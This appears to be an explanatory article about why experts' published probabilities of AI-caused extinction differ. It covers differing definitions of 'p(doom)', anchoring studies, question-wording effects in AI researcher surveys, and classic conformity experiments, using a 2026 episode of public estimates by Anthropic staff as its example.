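# How social setting, conformity and anchoring affect experts' stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

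## What happens when an expert gives a probability of AI catastrophe

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other loss from which humanity could not recover. AI researchers, company heads and commentators give such probabilities in interviews, on panels, on social media and in surveys, with figures ranging from practically zero to above 99%. Much of that spread is disagreement about AI. Some of it arises because people mean different things by P(doom). Some may also come from the setting, meaning who asks, who hears the answer, who has already answered, whether the answer is anonymous, and how the question is worded. Psychologists and forecasting researchers have studied such effects for decades, though seldom in AI experts.

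In September 2026 one expert's estimate became world news. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and explained why in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Less than an hour and a half later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (roughly, how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), reposted the message. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence,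 meaning AI far more capable than people. When Zeteo collected the exchange two days later in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), X counted 40.2 million views of Hubinger's post.

Hubinger volunteered his probability in public, under his own name, to support a colleague whose claim appeared directly below his. He chose the event, the time span and the form of the answer himself. The two men used different deadlines, "the end of the decade" (about 2030) and "the next decade" (to 2036). His ">10%" is a lower bound rather than a precise estimate, so someone who believes 11% and someone who believes 60% could both truthfully write it. Hubinger also described the risk from present models as low and said he was worried about AI improving itself. He did not explain how extinction would happen, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill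 All Humans'* (2026).

Other laboratory staff replied after seeing the number. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", though Fortune (2026) noted that he was posting in a personal capacity. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI reposted Hubinger's post and said he did not know his own probabilities for literal extinction, but called the pace of development terrifying.

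Within a day, publications in several countries had reported the figure, though not always as Hubinger gave it. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the "more than". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped it, and the article's summary added "without proper safeguards", a condition missing from Hubinger's post. The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, treated the man who resigned and the man who gave the ten-year span as one person. The subheading of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* put the risk slightly below an American football team's odds of reaching the playoffs, which treats a lower bound as a point estimate. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* reported the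 number in Chinese the next day. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed it with figures from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks (10% to 20%), Elon Musk (as high as 20%) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (25%), as if all four had answered the same question.

### What sort of number this is

A probability of human extinction is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly one person believes something. It cannot be a frequency, because there are no past cases to count. *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that a p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom has happened in a fifth of comparable cases. Someone whose probability is 10% finds the catastrophe exactly as credible as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten.

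Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different subjective probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake, but each person's probabilities must be consistent with one another. Anyone who gives 10% to extinction by 2036 must give at least 10% to extinction by 2050, because the later deadline includes the earlier one, and at least 10% to any broader disaster of which extinction is one form. A set of answers can therefore be inconsistent even when nobody can check any of them against events. Consistency doesn't show how much thought went into a number, however. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

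The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and probability. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He suggested that alarming numbers attract attention, which would mean that social setting affects the estimates. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes the term as an inside joke that became prominent in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI. That year, OpenAI also released GPT-4, and well-known scientists, including Hinton, began to warn the public.

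### One name, several events

As a forum joke, "p(doom)" didn't need a precise definition. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) listed some of its current meanings: the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person in all areas), or that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence. King counted about ten others.

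Three published figures refer to very different events. Hubinger's ">10%" is for the death of every human within ten years, with no condition attached. Amodei's 25%, given to Axios in 2025, was for things going "really, really badly", which could cover outcomes most people survive, and the quoted words give no deadline. Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote in April 2023 of a roughly 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, whenever that happens. In the same post he put the chance of extinction at only about 20%. Because the figures cover different outcomes and periods, Christiano's 50% does not show that he is five times as worried as Hubinger.

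The condition alone can account for a large gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one researcher says 50% and means "if superintelligence exists by 2036", while another says 10% and means "by 2036, whatever happens". If both think there is a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives by then, and that it is the only route to catastrophe, they agree exactly:

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

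The time span can matter as much. A constant risk of 10% per decade would add up to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But if nearly all the risk lies in a single transition during the next few years, the probability for the century would be barely higher than for the decade. So to convert one expert's estimate to the time span another expert used, we need to know how the first expert thinks the risk is spread over time.

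The choice of event can determine whether a person sounds alarmed or dismissive. Nathan Lambert, of the newsletter Interconnects, granted that Hubinger had at least been clear about his event. Lambert wrote that his own probability of complete extinction was too low to be worth discussing, but that AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure were well worth debating. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took a similar position in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, saying that cyberattacks and disinformation were serious risks but that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing everyone.

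Precise wording sometimes exposes disagreement. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) cites a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. These systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. If everyone dies by 2036, then at least a billion people have died by 2050, so a consistent forecaster cannot hold both Hubinger's figure and theirs. The gap is therefore a real difference of opinion, which cannot be established for most pairs of p(doom) figures.

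### Three numbers in one head, and one in the listener's

Even when the event is fixed, an expert may have more than one probability to give. Suppose a researcher, Lena, considers whether AI will kill all humans by 2036. She works through the arguments and evidence herself and reaches 30%, which is her independent impression. Her colleagues, who she thinks are as well informed as she is, average 10%, so she gives their view and hers equal weight and arrives at 20%, her all-things-considered view. When a television host then asks her for a figure, she is afraid of sounding unhinged and gives a stated probability of "at least 10%".

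Lena has not lied, since someone who believes the probability is 20% can truthfully say it is at least 10%. But viewers cannot work out her other two numbers from the one she gave, and if they compare it with another guest's independent impression, they are comparing different things. Experts rarely say which of those two numbers they are reporting, although Hinton has given both in public, and his independent impression was far higher. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", which might mean that he was giving an independent impression or only that he was not speaking for Anthropic.

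A fourth quantity is what the listener takes the number to mean, and the speaker has the least control over it. Axios observed that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Elsewhere, people hear it as they would hear a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, which nobody would tolerate. The writer Cal Newport took Hubinger's post as a threat and responded with an essay titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Gaydio reported that the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. People were using the number to guide policy within a day, though whether they should is a separate question.

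A listener's misunderstanding doesn't change what the expert believes, but an expert who expects to be misunderstood may adjust their next answer.

### Where experts give their numbers

Most public estimates come from one of five settings. The table gives the usual arrangement in each; particular cases vary.

| Setting | Who has already answered | Is the expert named? | Who hears | Who words the question |
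|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Nobody present, though the interviewer may quote other people's figures | Yes | The interviewer, then the public | The interviewer, often loosely |
| Live panel | Earlier speakers, in the expert's hearing | Yes | Fellow panellists, the room, often a recording | The moderator, aloud |
| Social media post | Anyone who posted before, sometimes in the same thread | Usually | Followers, employers, reporters, strangers | The expert |
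| Anonymous survey | Other respondents, out of sight | Not in the published results | The research team | The research team, in fixed text |
| Structured panel | Nobody in the first round; in later rounds, the other members | To the organisers, often not to other members | The organisers and the other members | The organisers, with a defined event and deadline |

These features occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. An expert who moves from an anonymous survey to a live panel is now named, has an audience, is exposed to earlier answers, and usually faces a vaguer question. If the expert's two estimates differ, comparing them is not enough to identify which change was responsible. The survey is not a neutral baseline either, because although its fixed wording removes one source of confusion, that wording or the answer options can raise or lower the estimate.

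### When a difference is a distortion

A setting distorts a stated probability when it changes the number without adding evidence relevant to the event. Suppose Lena lowers her probability from 20% to 12% because a fellow panellist describes a safety method she did not know about. She has learned something relevant, so the panel has not distorted her answer. It would have distorted her answer if she had lowered it because the previous panellist laughed at the question. Another expert's number, given without reasons, may be good evidence if that expert knows something she does not, but it is no evidence if she has already taken that knowledge into account.

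An expert can consistently give a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2036 and 15% by 2100, because these are different questions. But if the expert gives 5% and 15% for the same event by the same date because two surveys worded the question differently, the wording has distorted at least one of the answers.

By this standard, a distorted estimate is not necessarily less accurate, since the setting might happen to move an expert closer to the truth. The test has to be why the estimate moved, because nobody can look up the true probability of extinction and measure the error.

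The test is hard to apply to a single public answer. On 9 September, when Hubinger's figure was widely reported, Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of human extinction, according to Zeteo. In August he had said 10% to 20%. He may have moved to the bottom of his range because of the number in the headlines. He may also have been restating his earlier estimate as a round figure, or the interviewer may have suggested 10%. His two answers are consistent with all three explanations.

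The same goes for the larger suspicions about the episode. Coxon's account implies that experts understate the risk in public to seem sensible. Critics of Anthropic suspected the opposite, that talk of extinction weeks before the company sold shares to the public was marketing. Both pressures could exist and act on different people. Coxon was at least reporting what he had heard from colleagues, which is some evidence, but it is one man's testimony and doesn't show how large the effect is. To measure a distortion, researchers have to ask comparable people the same question in settings that differ in one known respect, preferably assigned at random.

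## Anchoring on numbers already heard and on the form of the question

An expert who gives a probability of human extinction today has almost certainly seen or heard someone else's first. Hubinger's "more than 10%", for example, was reported by CBS News and other outlets. Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen or heard, whether or not it is informative. Psychologists have mostly studied it by asking people questions that have known answers but that those people can't answer themselves. Nobody knows the answer to a question about extinction, so it is unclear how much of this research applies.

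The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65, though participants had no reason to think the wheel was relevant. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

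Researchers express the size of such an effect as an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel this is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the two groups ended up as far apart as their anchors. If the same index held for p(doom), which is a big assumption, two groups of experts who had just heard 10% and 50% would give medians about 14 percentage points apart.

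The index cannot show which of the two anchors moved the estimates. To find out, Jacowitz and Kahneman added a group that saw no anchor, as described in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates, so both were numbers some people would have given without an anchor. A study of p(doom) would need a similar group, but AI researchers who have never heard a p(doom) may be hard to find.

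### Three explanations

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop too early. In another of their experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so they produced their own anchors.

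Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, argued instead that anchoring comes from selective recall. To decide whether the true value could be as high as the anchor, people look for reasons why it might be, and they still have those reasons in mind when they make their own estimate. In support, they found a weaker effect when people compared the anchor with one dimension of an object (the height of the Brandenburg Gate) but estimated another (its width).

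*A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring* (Frederick and Mochon, 2012) proposed that an anchor changes how people use the scale without changing what they believe about the object. Participants gave a lower weight for a giraffe if they had just estimated the weight of a raccoon. On this theory, their idea of the giraffe's size stayed the same, but a given number of pounds seemed like more after they had considered a raccoon's weight.

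What a change in someone's p(doom) means depends on which explanation is right. Suppose a moderator asks a researcher whether the risk is above or below 50%, and her answer rises from 10% to 20%. If selective recall is responsible, she has been thinking about ways AI could kill everyone, and she may now be more worried than she was. If the scale is responsible, she is as worried as before but expresses it with a different number. If insufficient adjustment is responsible, more effort might bring her back to 10%. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, found that warnings and payment reduced anchoring in people who had generated the anchor themselves, but not in people who had received it from the experimenter. Different explanations are probably right for different kinds of anchor.

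### Estate agents, lawyers and 36 samples

Anchoring also affects professionals. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, tour a house and read a thick packet of information about it. The packets differed only in the listing price. Agents who saw $65,900 valued the house at about $67,800 on average, and agents who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,200, which gives an anchoring index of 0.41. For students the index was 0.48. Few agents named the listing price among their main considerations. However, a listing price is normally some evidence of what a house is worth, so giving it weight can be reasonable.

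That defence does not apply when the anchor comes from a roll of dice. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave German legal professionals the file of a shoplifting case and had them throw a pair of dice to determine the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to show a total of 3 or 9. Participants who threw 3 chose an average sentence of about 5.3 months, and those who threw 9 chose about 7.8 months, an anchoring index of 0.42. The experiment was small, with 52 participants.

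Anchoring has also survived replication better than many findings in psychology. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the first "Many Labs" project, repeated 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Four of the tests were anchoring questions of the Jacowitz and Kahneman type, such as the population of Chicago. The differences between high and low anchors ranged from about 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, against 0.93 in the original. However, Klein and colleagues correctly told participants that the true value lay above the low anchor or below the high one, so some of the difference was reasonable learning. The participants were also mostly students and internet volunteers.

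There is good evidence that arbitrary numbers shift lay people's estimates, and fair evidence that they shift professionals' estimates on a task from their own field. The estate agents and lawyers in these studies do that task often and get some feedback from buyers and higher courts, whereas no AI researcher has received feedback on an estimate of human extinction.

### The first speaker's figure and one's own last answer

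On a panel, the previous speaker supplies the anchor, as the researchers did in the wheel experiment. In sequential anchoring, an earlier answer in a series pulls the next one toward it, whether the earlier answer came from someone else or from the same person.

A simple model shows how it might work on a panel. Let u be the probability a speaker would have given unprompted, f the figure she has just heard and α the strength of the anchoring, between 0 and 1. Her stated probability is then

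s = (1 − α)u + αf

If α is 0.4, roughly the value for the estate agents, and the opening speaker says 40%, a second speaker whose own estimate is 5% says 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 40 = 19%. If the opening speaker had said 1%, the second would have said 3.4%. A third speaker, also at 5%, who anchors on the second speaker's 19% says 10.6%, so the opening figure's influence shrinks with each speaker. If all the later speakers have estimates of 5% and anchor on the opening 40% instead, they all say 19%, which looks like agreement to the audience. The linear formula is only a convenience and is probably wrong for very small probabilities.

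Nobody appears to have run this experiment with AI experts, but there is some evidence from experts in another field. *Olympic Medals as Fruits of Comparison?* (Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner, 2006) found that judges at the 2004 Olympics scored a gymnast higher when the previous gymnast had scored well. Coaches influence the order of the gymnasts, so anchoring may not explain the whole correlation. On a panel, a speaker who moves towards a fellow expert's number may also be learning from it, so pure anchoring is only the movement that would remain if she knew the number was arbitrary.

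An expert's own previous answer can also act as an anchor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that members of the institute's standing panel on AI had raised their expectations of AI's impact since answering nine months earlier. If they remembered their old answers and adjusted too little, their opinions changed more than their answers did. With α = 0.4, someone whose opinion had moved from 20% to 40% would report 32%. Tversky and Kahneman described a related problem when people give a range. People start from a best estimate and do not move far enough from it in either direction, so their ranges are too narrow. In most of the studies they reviewed, ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time missed it about 30% of the time.

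### Percentages against odds

The form of a question can also supply an anchor, and a striking example on extinction comes from a survey of lay people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) presented its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on short-range forecasts) gave and debated probabilities of catastrophe. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who were asked to answer in percentages. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten reference probabilities and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The references included a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

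| Event by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when asked for 1-in-X, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both ratios are close to six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% risk of extinction corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 30 million to about 270. A government that cared about expected deaths would reach opposite conclusions from the two surveys, even though the respondents came from the same sample.

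The follow-up changed both the unit and the examples, so we can't conclude from it that percentages inflated the first number or that the second is the true one. Someone who has just read about lightning and presidents may think sensible answers are odds of one in millions. A reader of the announcement argued that the anchoring went in both directions, since a request for a percentage also suggests a number between 1 and 99. Another reader thought the low-probability examples had the larger effect, and proposed a test. One group would see the lightning and president examples written as percentages (0.0003% and 0.00001%), and another would answer in odds after everyday examples such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die. Comparing these groups with the original two would separate the effect of the unit from that of the examples.

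The examples may have lowered the answers, since asking for odds evidently does not, on its own, drive people towards tiny numbers. Tversky and Kahneman had also asked for odds, but without examples of rare events, and the answers implied higher probabilities. For each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group named a value that they thought it had only a 10% chance of falling below, or of exceeding. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave odds on which side of them the true value fell. If the form of the question made no difference, the second group should have answered 9 to 1, but they answered 3 to 1, which is closer to even odds. Neither form was accurate. Events to which the first group had in effect given 10% happened 24% of the time, and events to which the second group gave an average of 34% happened 26% of the time.

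Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, written with the institute, explained that small probabilities are unstable because people tend to treat an unlikely event as impossible until somebody asks them to think about it, and then give it too much weight. One proposed remedy was to have forecasters judge whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning. The wheel experiment used nearly the same procedure. The comparison may still help, because the risk of lightning is a real quantity, but the organisers would have to vary the known risk between forecasters to keep it from becoming the new anchor.

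### An expert figure inside an argument

People can also hear a number as part of an argument. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, tested arguments for AI risk on about 500 people. One was an appeal to expert opinion, which included the claim that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Readers gave lower probabilities after reading it, even though it was an argument for AI risk.

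A commenter on the results suggested that people first state a probability higher than they really believe, then shift towards the expert number they are shown. The commenter took the typical starting point to be about 1 in 9, or 11%, and doubted that the world would look as it does if the median person really expected that. If people start at 11% and the anchor is 5%, anchoring predicts that their stated probability will fall.

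The result can also be explained without any bias, because a reader who guessed 11% and then learned that specialists say 5% has good reason to lower the estimate. To distinguish this explanation from anchoring, the group would have to give some readers the same argument with no figure, and others a figure from an obviously irrelevant source. Under either explanation, people who quote the 5% to raise alarm may reduce it among readers who already say 10% or more.

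### How wording changes researchers' answers

The 5% comes from surveys of AI researchers by the same group, which are the best evidence from AI experts on how question wording affects answers. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and gave different people different versions of the extinction question.

| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
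|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

Anyone who quotes a single number from this survey has chosen one version of the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, gives the 100-year mean of 14.4% as the researchers' estimate. Adding that deadline lowered the mean a little, as it should. But the median for the version about losing control of AI was twice the median for the general question. Extinction through loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general.

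The doubling of the median overstates the difference in opinion. People tend to give round percentages, and the next popular one after 5% is 10%, so a small change in opinion can double the median. The means differ by only about a fifth. Some respondents may also have read the version about control as a conditional question, about what would happen if people could not control advanced AI. Naming a cause probably raises the answers by making the outcome easier to imagine, which is not anchoring in the strict sense because none of the versions contains a suggested probability.

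The same survey produced a much larger gap on dates. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. It didn't reach 50% for the full automation of every occupation until 2116, 69 years later. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, attributes the gap to little more than the change from "tasks" to "occupations". Connacher Murphy of the institute replied that people can reasonably doubt that the two are the same. Researchers who got the occupations version also gave dates for particular jobs before the final question, and these dates could have anchored their answers.

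Grace and colleagues also asked half of the researchers for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and the other half for the probability that it would happen within a stated number of years. The two forms in principle describe the same belief, but researchers given fixed years made later forecasts. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, divided its respondents in the same way. Its instructions on percentages explained 0%, 50% and 100%, and answers above and below 50%, but gave no example of a very unlikely event, which makes them almost the opposite of the lightning examples. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) examine a similar choice of format in forecasting tournaments and note a significant gap in research on it.

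The 2023 survey is still the one to use for the effect of wording on researchers' extinction estimates. Grace wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon, in reply to a question from AlexChalk (2025) in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, but people were still waiting for them in March 2026. A later survey of AI researchers, covered by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That finding can't replace an extinction estimate, because someone who puts the risk at 2% could favour the same policy as someone who puts it at 50%.

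### Answer boxes, chains and lists

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people attending a talk by Soares at Harvard the general version of the extinction question. The audience chose from seven ranges (under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%), whereas the researchers had typed a number. The median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers.

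Ranges like these affect the answers people give, as Schwarz and colleagues showed in Germany in 1985 with a question about daily television viewing. When the options ran in small steps from under half an hour, 16% of respondents reported more than two and a half hours a day, compared with 38% when the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours". People apparently take the middle of a scale for the normal answer. On the Harvard form, the middle option was even odds, and a single option covered everything from 1 in 25 to 1 in 25 million. But the choice of options is unlikely to account for most of the gap. The audience had chosen to hear the co-author of a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the form's instructions were to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

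Bouchard's main complaint is that the answer options given to actual AI experts could have anchored them upwards. The institute's panel had to choose which of three scenarios, "slow", "moderate" or "rapid", would best match AI progress by the end of 2030. Even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of freelance software jobs of up to eight hours. Murphy answered that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that the panellists were sophisticated enough to see this. Perhaps they were, but finding out would require asking a second group the same question with a less advanced slow scenario.

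The way a question breaks up an event can also bias the answer, in a direction Tversky and Kahneman predicted. People anchor on the probability of a single step, so they overestimate the chance that every step in a chain will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one item on a list will. Arguments about AI risk take both forms. If catastrophe requires six steps in a row, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.8⁶, or 26%, and someone anchored on 80% will give a higher number. If there are instead ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 3% chance, the probability is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, again 26%, and someone anchored on 3% will give a lower number.

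### Is this anchoring at all?

Murphy described the percentages-and-odds result as a problem of eliciting and measuring low probabilities, not as a framing effect. His view has some merit. One reader of the announcement observed that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low and a 1-in-1,000 chance feels high, although they are the same. Some people may have no precise belief for an anchor to distort, only a vague opinion that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and they may pick whatever number seems to express it in the format they are given.

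But this is close to what Frederick and Mochon mean by anchoring, so part of the dispute is about the meaning of the word. The practical question is whether people's beliefs changed or only the numbers they gave. To find out, researchers could use a comparison without units, asking both groups whether extinction from AI by 2100 is more or less likely than a given person being killed by lightning. If people who say 2% also say "less likely than lightning", the 2% expressed a feeling rather than an estimate and shouldn't be used in calculations. If the group that saw percentages ranks AI above lightning and the other group does not, the form of the question has changed what they believe.

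The objection is stronger in other cases. "Tasks" and "occupations" may differ in meaning, the control version of the extinction question names a cause, and the expert's 5% is evidence. Only the wheel and dice experiments clearly show a meaningless number moving an estimate, and neither involved AI or an unprecedented event.

### Whether settled views protect experts

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the odds format would have affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds. The tournament supports the point about superforecasters. Their median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so being asked for a percentage did not keep their answers between 1% and 99%. Other experiments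 have found that people who know more about a subject are less susceptible to anchors. At the Harvard talk, eight of the ten self-described experts gave the same answer before and after, while 60% of those who knew little about the topic moved up. But this was a test of persuasion, and the answer ranges were so wide that a shift from 41% to 59% would not have registered.

Other evidence is less reassuring. The estate agents did only slightly better than the students. *What have I just done?* reports that anchors influenced people's judgements even of their own recent behaviour, which they should have known better than anyone. Many AI experts may not have settled views on extinction, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. An expert who has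 said "10%" in every interview for three years will resist a new anchor partly because that figure is already a strong anchor.

"Less affected" could also describe anything from a small effect to a very large one, since the odds format lowered the public's answers by a factor of 600,000. The tournament's domain experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100. If the odds format lowered their answers by a factor of 10,000, that median would become about 1 in 330,000. A factor of two would make it 1.5%, a change few people would care about. No published experiment settles which is closer to the truth.

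Randomised experiments with AI researchers have tested the wording of the event and the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities. Nobody seems to have published a test in which AI experts estimate the probability of extinction after being given a random number, answer in odds with and without examples of rare events, choose from different sets of ranges, or speak in a random order on a panel. Murphy wrote in November 2025 that the institute was building tests of framing and of the elicitation environment into its expert panel and would share more of them later.

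## Conformity and learning from others

Seeing a number can pull a person's estimate towards it, even if the number came from a roll of dice. A colleague's estimate can have more influence because it may contain real information, and because the colleague may think less of anyone who gives a very different one. An expert who moves towards her colleagues' estimates may therefore have learned something from them or may only be avoiding awkwardness, and the probability she states could be the same in either case.

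### Two reasons to move towards a group

The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard gave these two reasons their names in their 1955 paper *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence leads people to accept what others say as evidence about the world, while normative influence leads them to conform to others' expectations to win approval or avoid disapproval.

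Comparing public and private answers separates normative from informational influence. If someone gives the group's answer aloud but returns to her own when nobody will know, the shift was normative. Suppose Lena, the invented researcher whose own reading of the evidence gave 30%, learns in a meeting that her colleagues are all near 10%. She says 14% in the meeting and writes 20% on an anonymous form that afternoon. Of her 16-point shift, the 6 points she reversed in private were normative. The other 10 were wholly or mostly informational, since anchoring would also persist in private and could account for some of them. The test works only if she believes the form is anonymous, and it can miss some normative influence if she sticks to her public answer to be consistent.

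Deutsch and Gerard had students compare the lengths of lines after hearing other people's wrong answers. Those who answered anonymously from behind partitions made fewer errors than those who sat face to face with the group, but they still made some, so fear of disapproval can't have been the only cause. Errors rose when the groups competed for a prize, which gave each member a reason not to let the others down. Errors fell steeply when students wrote down their own answer before hearing anyone else's.

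### A light that did not move and lines that did not match

Twenty years earlier, Muzafer Sherif had studied conformity on a question that people could not answer by looking. In a completely dark room, a small, stationary point of light seems to move because the eye has nothing to compare it with. Sherif asked people to estimate how far it moved. When they judged alone, each person settled into a range, and the ranges differed widely. When two or three people called out their estimates together, their ranges converged, and people who later judged alone mostly kept to the group's range. Because the shift persisted in private, it was largely informational. Participants had treated one another's estimates as evidence, although the light had not moved and none of them had any real information about the distance.

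In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people in a group took turns saying aloud which of three lines matched another line. The answer was obvious, and people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. Only one person in each group was a real participant. The others worked for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real participants gave the wrong answer on 36.8% of these trials, according to the review of earlier work in *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023). About a quarter of them never followed the group. When one other person in the group answered correctly, participants' errors fell to about a quarter of their former level.

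Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 Asch-type conformity studies from 17 countries in a 1996 meta-analysis, *Culture and Conformity*. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and was higher in countries with more collectivist values. The entry *Studies of independence and conformity* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists two newer repetitions of Asch's experiment, both successful. One is a 2019 study from Bosnia and Herzegovina, and the other is by Franzen and Mader.

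| Study | Participants | Errors when the group was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asch, 1950s | 123 | 36.8% |
| 44 strict replications in Bond and Smith | Mostly male US students | 25% on average |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | 95 students | 35.4% |
| Franzen and Mader, no payment for accuracy | 99 students | 33% |
| Franzen and Mader, payment for accuracy | 103 students | 25% |

Franzen and Mader ran their experiment at the University of Bern. Each participant sat with five confederates and answered after four of them. The confederates were right on four comparisons and wrong on six. Everyone received 20 Swiss francs for taking part, and a randomly chosen half also earned one franc for each correct answer. Payment lowered the average number of errors from 1.97 to 1.47 out of six. So some participants followed the group only when a wrong answer didn't lose them money, which looks like normative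 influence. Most of the effect remained, but the payment was small.

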